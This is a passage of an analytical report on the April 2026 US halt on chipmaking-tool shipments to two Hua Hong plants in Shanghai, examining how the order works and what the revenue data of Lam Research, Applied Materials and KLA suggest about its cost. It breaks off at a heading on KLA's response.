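# The April 2026 halt on chip tool shipments to Hua Hong and its effect on Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA

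## What the Commerce Department ordered and which plants it covers

In the week of 20 April 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered several makers of chipmaking equipment to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants. Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry, or contract manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. The order is one of a series of US export controls meant to keep China from making the most advanced chips, especially those used for artificial intelligence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls.

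The American companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA have the most obvious stake in the order. All three sell heavily to Chinese chipmakers, and each has recently earned roughly a quarter to a third of its revenue in China. How much the order could cost them depends on what it covers, but the Commerce Department published nothing. Almost everything outsiders know comes from one Reuters story, which Karen Freifeld wrote on 28 April from the accounts of unnamed sources.

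### The tools and the nodes

A chip plant repeatedly lays thin films of material on a silicon wafer and cuts patterns into them until the layers form circuits. Lam specialises in deposition, which adds a film, and etching, which removes the unwanted parts of it. Applied Materials has the broadest range of the three companies, with machines for deposition, etching and several other steps. Its quarterly report lists lithography, which prints the circuit pattern with light, as a market it does not serve (Applied Materials, 2026).

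KLA mostly sells process control equipment, which inspects wafers for defects and measures whether each layer has the right dimensions. In the quarter to 31 March 2026, wafer inspection made up 51% of its revenue and patterning products 18% (KLA, 2026). Another 23% came from services, largely subscription-like contracts to maintain machines already installed.

Engineers sort chipmaking technology into generations called nodes and label them in nanometres (nm). The number no longer matches any one measurement on the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The 28 nm node is mature, and plants worldwide use it for everyday electronics. A 7 nm process is advanced enough to make AI chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the only Chinese company that can currently make chips at 7 nm, according to Reuters.

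### Which Hua Hong

Hua Hong is the name of more than one organisation, and press reports have not always distinguished between them. Hua Hong Group is the state-backed parent. Huali Microelectronics is the group's contract chipmaking business and runs Fab 6, one of the two plants covered by the order. Hua Hong Semiconductor is the company whose shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai.

Reuters's sources referred to Huali and the parent group, but some versions of the story included stock codes for the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard printed the code 1347 beside the name Hua Hong when it carried the story, and an earlier Reuters version attached the Shanghai code to the restricted plants. Hua Hong Semiconductor's accounts may therefore be the wrong place to look for what these plants spend on American tools.

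### The order as Reuters reported it

According to two people familiar with the matter, the department wrote to "at least a handful" of companies about new restrictions on "tools and other materials" bound for two Hua Hong facilities. US officials believed these plants might make China's most sophisticated chips. The two plants were Fab 6, in Shanghai, and Fab 8a, which does not appear on Huali's website and which the sources thought was still under construction. Reuters reported that the letters also aimed to prevent shipments to Huali.

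That last detail leaves it unclear whether the restriction applies to two addresses or to Huali as a customer. American toolmakers could keep supplying Huali's other plants in the first case but not in the second. A day later, Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) that it was unclear whether the ban covered other Hua Hong facilities or whether other American manufacturers had received letters.

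Reuters also did not list the goods. "Certain" tool shipments could mean only the machines suited to advanced nodes or nearly everything a plant buys, and "other materials" may or may not include spare parts. Whether the letters stop only new equipment or also maintenance of the machines already in Fab 6 matters a good deal to companies that earn steady income from servicing machines they sold years ago.

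Reuters softened its wording during the day. Its earlier version said the department had written to "numerous" companies about plants that officials believed "will" make China's most sophisticated chips. The later version changed "numerous" to "multiple" and "will" to "may". The change to "may" matters more because it presents officials as less certain about what the plants will make.

Reuters reported only that Lam, Applied and KLA were "among those believed to have received a letter". FDD stated as fact that the department had sent letters to all three, as did the market research firm TrendForce in its news item *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026). Both relied on Reuters, so their firmer wording is not additional evidence.

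A Commerce spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters, and the three companies and Hua Hong did not immediately reply. KLA's quarterly report, public by 30 April, discusses export controls at length, covering the rules of 2022 and 2023, further rules in December 2024 and January 2025, and a September 2025 rule on subsidiaries. It mentions neither Hua Hong nor a letter. KLA disclosed that US customs officers had recently held up some of its products bound for China because of questions about the customer or the products' capabilities, but it did not connect this with any order from BIS.

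The Applied report is a better test because it runs to 26 July, three months after the letters, but its discussion of trade restrictions does not mention them either. The omission is weak evidence either way, because companies write these passages in general terms and a company could have received a letter and judged the likely loss too small to single out. BIS also does not appear to have publicly confirmed the letters since April. As of early December 2026, all three companies are best described as reported recipients.

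### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, unlike most export controls, which are published rules that bind everyone who ships the goods. The name comes from the export regulations, which require an exporter to get a licence for a shipment once BIS has informed the exporter that it needs one.

Officials first conclude that sending certain goods to a particular customer carries too great a risk of helping an activity they want to control, in this case advanced chipmaking. BIS then writes to selected exporters and identifies the goods and destinations. It does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or wait. Reuters described the letters as a way to bypass lengthy rule-writing and quickly impose new licensing requirements on specific companies.

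Once the company gets the notice, it may not send the covered goods to the covered destination without a licence, even if it could have lawfully shipped the same machine the day before. The ban also covers orders placed before the notice, unless the letter makes an exception.

A company that still wants the sale applies to BIS for a licence, stating what it wants to ship, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it. BIS normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before it approves the application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. KLA warns investors that any licence it gets may last only a short time, and that failure to get licences has already forced it to return substantial deposits to customers in China. Applied says the process may be "difficult and time-consuming".

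The order legally requires the companies to apply for licences, and it stops sales for as long as BIS withholds them, so Reuters could fairly call it a halt and FDD an immediate ban. Nobody outside has seen the text of the letters, so it is unknown whether BIS told the companies to expect refusal or promised to judge each application on its merits. The answer may matter as much to the companies' revenue as the list of plants.

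A company that ignores such a letter risks penalties for breaking export law, which KLA says can include fines, criminal proceedings and the loss of export privileges. Applied has particular reason to be careful because of a February 2026 settlement, in which it agreed to pay BIS $253 million to end an inquiry into shipments to certain customers in China. The settlement also left Applied under a suspended order. If BIS lifted the suspension, Applied could no longer export certain of its products from the United States.

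Each letter binds only its recipient, so toolmakers that did not receive one, such as foreign competitors, can continue under the ordinary rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the order as an overdue first step, but told Reuters that to have any effect it had to cover everything American toolmakers ship, "including from their overseas subsidiaries". KLA, for instance, has factories in Germany, Israel, Singapore and China. It is also unclear from the reporting whether the letters cover machines shipped from those factories.

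### Why these two plants

The case against Fab 6 rests mainly on Reuters reporting from March 2026. Huali began research and development on 7 nm chips at the site in 2025, with help from SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker backed by Huawei. Huali wanted to be able to process a few thousand wafers a month at that node by the end of 2026. This is a small volume compared with the tens of thousands a modern plant may process, but it would give China a second company able to make 7 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *US stops exports of chip-making tools to China's number two chip maker* describes the project as part of a drive by Beijing to raise output of leading-edge chips fivefold in the next couple of years.

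The project was even more sensitive because its likely customer was Huawei, a Chinese technology group that designs AI chips and is on a US trade blacklist. Other sources told Reuters that Huawei had been working with Hua Hong and planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. Success at Fab 6 would make Huawei less dependent on a single supplier. These accounts, all from unnamed sources, describe plans and do not establish that Fab 6 had sold any 7 nm chips by April.

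Reuters did not report a process node or product for Fab 8a. The plant matters to the toolmakers because it is unfinished, and a new plant has to buy all its equipment, while a running one mostly adds to what it has. One of the Reuters sources made this connection when warning that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

The department needed letters because its existing controls depend on what an exporter knows about a plant. Since 2022, BIS has restricted American equipment for Chinese plants that make advanced chips. For logic chips, the kind that do the computing, the threshold is about 14 to 16 nm, so the controls cover a plant producing at 7 nm, but only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, what the plant makes. Huali's website describes Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm facility, which would make it an ordinary customer with a mature process.

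The equipment a plant buys does not show whether it will make 28 nm or 7 nm chips. Many deposition, etching and inspection tools can serve more than one node, and a small 7 nm line can be set up in the same building as a large 28 nm one. Chinese plants also lack the newest lithography machines, because the Netherlands does not let ASML, the only maker, sell them to China. They reach 7 nm with an older type that 28 nm plants also use, by printing and etching some layers several times. A toolmaker could ship an etching machine to Fab 6 in the honest belief that it would be used for 28 nm chips, and the machine could later be moved to a 7 nm line.

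Once BIS has named the plant, the company needs a licence for the sale, whatever it knows or believes about the process inside. This is probably the letters' main effect on Fab 6. So they may also block equipment for 28 nm production that the general rules would have allowed, and those are the sales the three companies had most reason to expect.

### What has become of the order since April

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the department has withdrawn the letters, widened them or turned them into a general rule. But BIS could amend or cancel a letter as privately as it sent it. US law also keeps licence applications confidential, so the department could have approved some shipments to Fab 6 without outsiders knowing.

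In 2022 the department sent similar letters to chip designers and to these same three toolmakers, and the restrictions later became rules for the whole industry. Reuters noted that the department has used such letters fairly often under the Trump administration, but that their restrictions have not always become regulations.

In early June a reporter asked China's commerce ministry about a move by the US Commerce Department to close chip-related "regulatory loopholes". Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026), which reports the briefing, does not identify the measure or mention Hua Hong or chipmaking tools, so it is not evidence that BIS had broadened the April letters.

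More is known about the interim final rule that BIS issued on 16 November. The Chinese state news agency's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) describes it as a rule on remote access to American AI technology, with new licence requirements for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). It covers finished chips and their remote use, and nothing in either report suggests that it changed what Lam, Applied or KLA may send to a factory in Shanghai.

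Hua Hong might also have been restricted because of its owners. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extends existing restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned by parties on certain US lists. These include the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive regulated American goods without a licence. BIS suspended the rule for one year in November 2025. If it returned, it would cover Hua Hong only if listed parties owned at least half of the company. According to FDD, neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions in late April, although the Pentagon had reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its list of Chinese military companies in November 2025.

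Congress is considering a broader measure, the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would name Hua Hong as a restricted entity, along with SMIC, Huawei and the leading Chinese memory makers. TrendForce reported that it would also press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it on 22 April, the same week as the letters. If the bill became law, it would matter much less which Hua Hong plant makes which chips.

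China's public response has focused far more on US controls in general than on this order. On 29 April, the day after the Reuters story, the foreign ministry said it had repeatedly stated its position on US chip exports, and it called on Washington to help keep supply chains stable, according to the headline service Newsquawk. In a formal response to the MATCH Act, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the bills would severely undermine the international trade order if they passed and that China would follow their progress closely.

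At the June briefing, the ministry's spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security and urged it to correct its "wrong practices". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun went a little further in response to the November rule, calling the American restrictions economic coercion and saying that China would take unspecified "necessary steps" to protect its rights. As Xinhua reported the remarks, neither spokesperson mentioned Hua Hong or announced a measure against an American toolmaker.

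## Lam Research: the largest China share of the three

When the letters went out, Lam Research got a larger share of its revenue from China than Applied Materials or KLA did. For the quarter to 29 March 2026, Lam Research (2026) reported revenue of $5.84 billion, with 34% of it, or about $1.99 billion, from China. South Korea and Taiwan, its next largest markets, accounted for 23% each.

Lam's quarterly releases give a single figure for all of China, so the $1.99 billion includes Hua Hong's purchases but doesn't list them separately. The order reportedly concerns two plants of this one customer, so the China total is a very high upper limit on Lam's quarterly exposure.

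### What the China figure includes

Lam's China revenue includes sales to foreign-owned plants in China, such as the memory chip plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Nothing in Reuters's account suggests that the letters affect these plants, so any estimate of Lam's loss should first subtract their share of the $1.99 billion. Lam has not published that share. It has disclosed only whether revenue from foreign-owned and Chinese-owned plants rose or fell in the following quarter, which its chief financial officer, Doug Bettinger, described in July.

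Lam gives a rough split between new machines and everything else, but only for the company as a whole. In the March quarter, it took in $3.73 billion (64% of revenue) from what it calls systems and $2.11 billion (36%) from customer support. If Chinese customers had bought in the same proportions, they would have spent about $1.27 billion on systems and $720 million on support. These estimates are only illustrative, because Chinese customers may well differ from the average. A foundry that is still adding capacity spends more on new machines, relative to maintenance, than one that has been running unchanged for years.

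The labels are also misleading, because customer support includes new equipment as well as spare parts, service and upgrades. Lam sells this equipment, a line called Reliant, for older processes. Huali describes Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm plant, so some of the machines it buys could count as "support". Other mature-node machines count as systems, since Bettinger cites Chinese mature-node spending when explaining changes in systems revenue. So even a China-only version of this split would not show how much of Lam's business with Huali would survive if the letters stopped new machines but allowed maintenance.

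### The forecast Lam gave in the week of the letters

Lam published its results for the March quarter, the third of its financial year, on Wednesday 22 April. This was the same week as the letters and six days before Reuters reported them. On the call with analysts that afternoon, Bettinger said that China's share had slipped from 35% to 34% and that he expected Chinese revenue to decline in the June quarter. In his prepared remarks, reproduced in JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, he did not say how large the decline would be or why he expected it. Lam forecast total revenue of $6.6 billion for the June quarter, plus or minus $400 million.

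The letter could have prompted that warning, but Reuters gives only the week in which BIS sent it. Lam had at least a day to adjust its forecast if BIS wrote on the Monday or Tuesday, but the forecast was already out by the Thursday.

But Lam had other reasons to expect a fall. Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* from October 2025, six months before the order, lists declining Chinese revenue among the company's risks and gives an expected share below 30%. Demand for older-node equipment was also weakening by April. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Bettinger mentioned softer mature-node spending as a drag on Reliant.

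Bettinger said that customers' advance payments also fell by roughly $300 million during the March quarter, to their lowest level in nearly four years. He did not say which customers accounted for the fall. The halt cannot have caused it, because the quarter ended three weeks before the letters.

In October 2025, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors that guidance for the December quarter included a loss of roughly $200 million from the Affiliates Rule, according to Asianet Newsable, and the company forecast a $600 million loss from the rule for 2026. The April release gives no such estimate for any order. Lam Research's *Form 8-K* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on the same day, covers the quarterly results and has no separate item on a letter.

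If Lam already had the letter and expected to lose as much as it had under the Affiliates Rule, it probably would have said something. But if it had received the letter a day earlier, it might still have been working out what the letter covered. On balance, the April warning looks more like the continuation of a decline Lam already expected than a first sign of the Hua Hong order.

### China revenue before and after the order

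The dollar amounts in the table are Lam's total revenue multiplied by China's share for each quarter. The totals for the two quarters of 2025 come from Lam Research (2025) and Lam Research (2026), and those for March and June 2026 come from the company's later releases. For the September 2026 quarter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) gives the dollar amount directly.

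| Quarter ending | Total revenue | China share | China revenue | Revenue elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2025 | $5.32bn | 43% | $2.29bn | $3.0bn |
| 28 December 2025 | $5.34bn | 35% | $1.87bn | $3.5bn |
| 29 March 2026 | $5.84bn | 34% | $1.99bn | $3.9bn |
| 28 June 2026 | $6.72bn | 26% | $1.75bn | $5.0bn |
| 27 September 2026 | $8.22bn | 35% | $2.88bn | $5.3bn |

Lam rounds the share to a whole percentage point, so the calculated amounts for the first four quarters could be off by around $30 million either way. The rounding alone could hide a loss of that size at Hua Hong.

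The June quarter is the first that the order could have affected. It began on 30 March, and about ten weeks of it remained when the department sent the letters. Lam's sales to China fell by about $240 million, or 12%. China's share of Lam's sales fell more steeply, from 34% to 26%, because sales in the rest of the world grew by $1.1 billion in the same three months. That growth would have reduced China's share to about 29% even if sales to China had not changed.

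Lam's revenue from China then rose 65% to $2.88 billion in the September quarter, the highest of the five quarters. (EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) puts it at $2.89 billion.) China's share of revenue was still eight percentage points lower than a year earlier, but the dollar amount was about 26% higher because Lam's total revenue had grown so much.

Lam's revenue from China was about $4.63 billion in the June and September quarters combined, up from $3.86 billion in the previous two quarters, so the order did not shrink its Chinese business as a whole. These figures would be hard to reconcile with an order that closed off most of the mature-node market, but they are consistent with one that closed off two plants. Other customers only had to increase their purchases by more than Hua Hong's fell, and the September quarter's increase of about $1.1 billion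 easily allows for that.

The increase is hard to interpret without knowing which customers were behind it. If it came mainly from Chinese-owned foundries, the companies most like Hua Hong were still buying freely, and perhaps Hua Hong was too at its other plants. If it came mostly from foreign-owned plants, we could infer very little about Hua Hong from the total. The timing of a few large deliveries can also affect a single quarter's total.

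### The fall among Chinese-owned customers

On the July results call, Bettinger said that revenue from multinational companies' plants in China grew in the June quarter while revenue from domestic customers declined, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Total China revenue fell by about $240 million, so sales to Chinese-owned customers must have fallen by more than that.

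Some of the fall was in the part of the market where Hua Hong operates. Foundries' share of Lam's systems revenue fell from 54% in the March quarter to 44% in the June quarter, or from about $2.01 billion to $1.87 billion worldwide. Bettinger said that customers in China spent less on mature nodes, and that spending elsewhere on 2 and 3 nm production and on advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) largely offset the decline. The Chinese decline was therefore probably larger than the overall fall in foundry sales, which was about $140 million.

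A halt to shipments to Fab 6 would produce this pattern in Lam's accounts, but so would an ordinary slowdown at China's mature-node plants. Lam had expected weaker Chinese sales since the previous autumn, and SMIC and other Chinese foundries also buy such equipment. Unless other domestic customers were buying more, the total decline among domestic customers is a rough upper limit on the damage from Hua Hong in those ten weeks, but the figures do not show that Hua Hong accounts for any of it.

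Bettinger also said that China had declined "as we expected it would". This is more reassuring if the letter reached Lam after the April call, because Lam would have made its forecast without it, and a result in line with that forecast would mean that the order cost Lam little at first. If the letter came earlier, the forecast may have already included the loss. Lam had not published a figure for the expected fall, so outsiders cannot check how close the result came.

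### What Lam said about China after the order

Neither Archer nor Bettinger mentioned Hua Hong or a Commerce Department letter in their prepared remarks on 29 July, three months after Reuters named Lam as a likely recipient. When an analyst asked about demand in China, management said it still expected spending on wafer fab equipment there to be flat or slightly higher, according to the summary StatementDog provides with the transcript. It expected investment by international companies to grow and investment by domestic ones to fall, with some seasonal swings. That forecast covers all suppliers to the Chinese market, so it could hold even if Lam lost a customer to a competitor.

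The July release gives no sign of a new problem either. The risk passage in Lam Research (2026) repeats the April release's warning that export controls "may inhibit our ability to sell our products". As with the KLA and Applied reports, such general wording is weak evidence.

Like KLA, Lam could also have to return deposits if it cannot get licences. Any refund would reduce deferred revenue, the money that Lam has received or billed but not yet counted as sales. Deferred revenue rose by $213 million in the June quarter, and Bettinger named customer down payments as the largest reason. But new deposits from other customers could easily have covered a refund to one Chinese foundry, so the increase rules out only a very large refund.

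Lam was more direct in October. According to EconoTimes, the company said in its quarterly report for September that expanded US licensing requirements had limited its access to the Chinese market and reduced its revenue. It warned that the effect could grow and that the requirements exposed it to more foreign competition.

This is an admission of actual losses, which is stronger than a warning of possible ones. But EconoTimes does not connect the losses to any particular order or customer, and its description fits the restrictions BIS has imposed since 2022 as well as it fits the April letters. The record September quarter does not contradict the admission, because Lam can sell more in China than it did a year ago and still sell less than it would have without the controls.

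### Strong demand elsewhere

Many customers in Lam's market have wanted more equipment than the industry can supply. In April, Archer estimated worldwide spending on wafer fab equipment in 2026 at $140 billion, up from a January estimate of $135 billion, and by July he expected it to pass $150 billion. Bettinger said in April that delivery times were getting longer, and in July Archer described shortages across the industry.

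In these conditions, Lam may soon find another buyer for a machine it cannot send to Shanghai, though it might have to adapt the machine first, since customers order machines for particular processes. If the machine has not been built, Lam might use the factory time to build one for another chipmaker. Lam would still lose the sale to Hua Hong, but its total revenue might barely change, and its revenue from Taiwan or South Korea might even rise.

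This makes Lam's overall results a poor measure of the order's effect. The company beat the midpoint of its guidance by about $120 million in both the June and September quarters, and it expects $8.6 billion for the December quarter, again plus or minus $400 million. With a range that wide, Lam could lose a customer worth $100 million or $200 million a quarter and still meet its forecast.

The order's reach may also depend on where Lam builds its machines. Archer said in July that the company has factories in Oregon, California and Ohio, and abroad in Malaysia, Taiwan, South Korea and Austria. The Malaysian factory is the largest, and MarketBeat reports that Lam planned to open a second one of about the same size there in the second half of 2026. If the letters covered only shipments from the United States, Lam could still supply Huali from abroad wherever the general rules allowed it.

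## Applied Materials: a higher China forecast after the order

Applied Materials was the last of the three companies to report, on 14 May 2026, sixteen days after Reuters made the order public. If BIS had written to the company, management would have had about three weeks by then to estimate its potential losses. Even so, the chief financial officer, Brice Hill, told investors in Applied Materials' *Q2 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected business in China to be "flat to slightly higher" in calendar 2026. In August he raised the forecast to an increase, led by investment in 28 nm production. Huali advertises Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm plant.

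Neither Hill nor the chief executive, Gary Dickerson, mentioned Hua Hong or export controls in the prepared remarks on either occasion. In October 2025, Applied had estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it $110 million in one quarter and $600 million in the following financial year. The lack of a similar estimate in May is better evidence of a small loss than Lam's silence on 22 April, because Lam may not have had its letter by then. It is still only moderate evidence, since a company may see no need to single out a loss that rising sales elsewhere will cover.

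### How the forecast rose

Applied Materials was gloomier about China in November 2025, when management expected spending on wafer fab equipment there to fall in 2026, according to the company's *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Management also said it was "not anticipating significant changes to market restrictions", so the forecast did not account for an order like the one in April.

The outlook had improved by 12 February, when Dickerson said in Applied Materials' *Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected equipment spending by the customers Applied calls ICAPS to be "approximately flat", both worldwide and in China. These customers make chips for cars, sensors, power supplies, communications and connected devices, mostly on mature nodes. In May Hill expected both Applied's China business and its worldwide ICAPS business to be flat or slightly up. On 13 August Hill said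 in Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that China revenue would now increase.

The forecast was therefore already rising before the letters and kept rising after them. But the November and February forecasts were about what customers would spend with all suppliers, while those of May and August were about Applied's own sales, which can also grow if the company takes business from competitors.

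Applied's "calendar 2026" runs from the quarter that ended in April 2026 through the one that ends in January 2027, which has 14 weeks instead of 13. The extra week lengthens the year by about 2%, so a business with unchanged weekly sales would still come out "slightly higher". Hill did not say whether he had adjusted for this.

### Two figures for China

Applied gave two different figures for China's share of revenue on 14 May. The results release, Applied Materials (2026), puts China revenue for the quarter to 26 April at $2.09 billion, or 27% of the total. On the call that afternoon, Hill gave China's share as 24%.

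The 27% is a share of all Applied's revenue, but the 24% is a share of revenue from only chip systems (new machines) and services. That leaves out the "Other" category, which includes equipment for making display screens.

The release gives enough detail to reconcile them. Chip systems brought in $5.97 billion in the April quarter and services $1.67 billion, which comes to $7.63 billion when added before rounding. China's 24% of that is about $1.83 billion. The remaining $0.26 billion of China revenue must have come from "Other", which brought in only $0.28 billion worldwide, so Chinese customers must have accounted for around nine-tenths of that category. Most of this was probably display equipment. Hill said in August that display would make up most of "Other" in the following quarter, though he gave no breakdown for April.

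The order concerns two chip plants, not screen factories, so the $1.83 billion is a better starting point for Applied's exposure and a fairer comparison with Lam's China revenue. The table shows the same calculation for the quarters before and after, using Applied's July-quarter release and the February call. The January figure for all China revenue is 30% of a $7.01 billion total.

| Quarter ending | Chip systems and services, worldwide | China's share of these | China chip revenue | All China revenue | Difference, probably mostly display |
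|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $6.70bn | 27% | $1.81bn | $2.10bn | $0.29bn |
| 26 April 2026 | $7.63bn | 24% | $1.83bn | $2.09bn | $0.26bn |
| 26 July 2026 | $8.82bn | 26% | $2.29bn | $2.51bn | $0.21bn |

The China chip revenue figure could be off by about $40 million either way because of rounding. China's $2.09 billion was 26.4% of April-quarter revenue, but Applied printed 27%, apparently so that the regional shares would add up to 100%. In July, it likewise printed 28% for a share just under 27.5%.

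### The first full quarter under the order

Applied's financial calendar suits a before-and-after comparison. Its April quarter ended on the Sunday of the week in which BIS sent the letters, so the order could have affected only the last few days of that quarter but all of the next one.

In that first full quarter, Applied's chip revenue rose by about $460 million, or 25%, in China and by 13% in the rest of the world. Other sales in China more than made up for whatever Applied lost at Fab 6 and Fab 8a.

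That is less impressive than it sounds, because Applied's China revenue varies widely from quarter to quarter. Between the April and July quarters of 2025, when no Hua Hong letters were in force, total China revenue rose by $774 million, from $1.77 billion to $2.55 billion. Between the same two quarters of 2026, it rose by $419 million. China revenue in the July 2026 quarter was 2% lower than a year earlier, and its share of Applied's total revenue had dropped from 35% to 28%. The 2026 rise was nearly half smaller than the 2025 rise, and the order could be the reason, but two years are too few to establish a usual summer increase, and a few large deliveries could account for the difference.

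Memory chips may also explain part of the July rise. Flash memory rose from 4% of Applied's chip systems revenue in the April quarter to 7% in the July quarter, or from roughly $240 million to $490 million worldwide. Some of that increase may have come from memory plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, which don't compete with Hua Hong, but Applied does not publish product sales by country.

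Applied's balance sheet also shows no sign of a large refund. Its contract liabilities, the closest equivalent to Lam's deferred revenue, rose by $701 million during the July quarter.

Applied's total revenue, like Lam's, is a poor guide to the order's effect. Its revenue in the July quarter was $9.12 billion, within its May forecast of $8.95 billion, plus or minus $500 million.

Applied's experience is harder to reconcile with Lam's. Lam's China revenue fell by 12% in the June quarter, which Bettinger blamed on weaker spending on mature nodes, while Applied was about to raise its forecast because of 28 nm investment. Both accounts can be true, because the companies' quarters end a month apart and they sell different machines, which plants install at different times. But since both companies reportedly received the letters, Applied's growth makes it a little less likely that the order was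 the main reason for Lam's decline.

### Where the 28 nm growth could come from

Hill said in August that investment in 28 nm foundry-logic would lead the increase in China, and that Applied had strong technology and market share there. Huali appears to be this kind of customer. If the letters had closed off a large part of China's 28 nm market, Applied should have lowered its forecast for this business.

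The simplest explanation is that other foundries are buying more. SMIC and several smaller companies also run mature processes, and the letters, as Reuters described them, do not restrict sales to these companies. The order may even have led some of them to buy earlier. Chinese foundries had just seen Hua Hong lose suppliers, and the MATCH Act was before Congress, so they had good reason to order machines while they still could. Applied's management did not mention early buying in its prepared remarks, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

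Hua Hong itself might account for some of the growth if Applied sold to plants that the letters don't cover, sold goods outside their scope, or obtained a licence.

Applied's forecast doesn't name Chinese customers or separate Chinese-owned plants from foreign-owned ones, so outsiders can't tell which customers account for the growth. Foundries other than Hua Hong are the most likely source, since that explanation doesn't require a gap in the letters or an unreported licence, but Applied's accounts would look the same if it were wrong.

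### How much the August forecast required

Hill did not say how large the increase would be, and a small one would have been easy to reach. Applied's China revenue in the first two quarters of its calendar 2026 was $4.59 billion, $271 million more than the $4.32 billion of a year earlier. Revenue for the full year would therefore rise unless the last two quarters fell short of the previous year's by at least that much.

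Those previous quarters were weak. Applied reported in November 2025 that China accounted for 25% of systems and services revenue in the quarter to October. The growth rates in its August guidance imply that systems and services revenue was about $6.4 billion that quarter, which puts China chip revenue at roughly $1.6 billion. In the January quarter, it was $1.8 billion. Two quarters at the July figure of $2.3 billion would exceed the total for those two quarters by nearly $1.2 billion.

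Applied could have lost several hundred million dollars of Hua Hong business in the second half and still met its forecast of an increase in its China business. The forecast is good evidence that management did not expect the order to damage that business as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the two Hua Hong plants.

The timing of the revision is more informative, because it shows that management was more optimistic about China after a full quarter under the order than it had been two weeks after the news broke. In May, Applied already knew that its China revenue for the April quarter was $313 million higher than a year earlier, yet it forecast a year that was flat or only slightly up. It must have expected the other three quarters together to be little better than the year before, and perhaps worse. The order could have been one reason for this caution, along with the weak mature-node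 spending that Applied had been predicting since the winter. July-quarter revenue was then $42 million lower than a year earlier, but Hill raised the forecast anyway. Either the quarter had gone better than he had feared, or customers had firmed up their plans for the autumn and winter.

### The November results

For the quarter to October 2026, Applied reported revenue of $10.41 billion, 53% more than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Dickerson said the chip systems business was on track to grow more than 40% in the calendar year. He had expected more than 20% in February and more than 30% in May.

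*Applied Materials Inc Earnings*, the market research company AlphaSense's summary of the 12 November call, reports that management expected China to grow in 2027, but more slowly than the markets driven by AI. Management also expected mature-node investment to pick up in 2027, faster outside China than inside it, and thought China would probably make up less than 25% of the business.

Applied's sales to China could rise even if China's share falls from 26% in July to below 25%. Applied's guidance for the quarter to January 2027 includes $8.7 billion from chip systems and $2.0 billion from services. 25% of that total would be almost $2.7 billion, more than the $2.29 billion that Chinese chipmakers spent with Applied in the July quarter. The share can also fall without new restrictions. If sales to China grew by 10% in a year and sales elsewhere by 35%, China's share would fall from 26% to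 about 22%.

AlphaSense's summary does not link the slower growth in China to Hua Hong or to export controls. Applied's own remarks in May and August do not make that link either, and the summary adds little further evidence because a summary of a long call leaves things out.

### The $252.5 million settlement

When the letters went out in April, Applied had recently paid for an earlier breach of the same controls. Hill told investors in February that the January-quarter results included a $252.5 million charge (rounded to $253 million in Applied's later releases) for what he called "an export controls compliance matter". He did not say on the call what Applied had shipped to China or by what route, and referred investors to a press release and a securities filing.

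Applied had disclosed the matter in its annual report for 2022, so the inquiry was more than three years old by the time of the Hua Hong order. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also looked into it, and Hill said both had closed their inquiries without taking action. The charge reduced Applied's operating profit for the January quarter by about 12%, to $1.83 billion. Applied is large enough to absorb that easily, but the suspended order that came with the settlement is a more serious threat, because 85% of its revenue in the July quarter came from customers outside the United States. Applied could supply some of them from abroad, since it also has factories in Europe and opened another in Singapore during that quarter, but it could hardly replace all its American exports.

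Applied's suspended export ban gives it a stronger reason than Lam or KLA to read an unclear letter broadly. If the letter restricts "certain" tools for Fab 6 but is vague about spare parts, or about a machine that Huali has ordered for another building, a lawyer at Applied would probably tell a salesperson to hold the shipment and ask BIS, even though the salesperson might think the sale is permitted. Applied could therefore lose more business at Huali than the letter required, and more than a competitor with the same letter and a cleaner record.

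Any such caution seems to have been largely limited to the named plants. Applied's chip equipment sales in China rose by a quarter in the three months after the order, and in August the company told investors that 28 nm plants there would lead its growth. Both would have been unlikely if it had become wary of Chinese foundries in general.

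## KLA: results the day after the order became public

On 29 April 2026, the day after the Reuters story, an analyst asked KLA's managers about a government letter while they were presenting results for the quarter to 31 March. According to MarketBeat's *KLA Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), they replied that they were still reviewing the letter, and called its effect on their June-quarter guidance and their comments about 2026 "fairly immaterial" and "contemplated in the guidance".

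KLA's answer is the closest thing to a company estimate of what the order would cost. Neither Lam nor Applied said anything comparable in its prepared remarks.

### Which letter, and how small a loss

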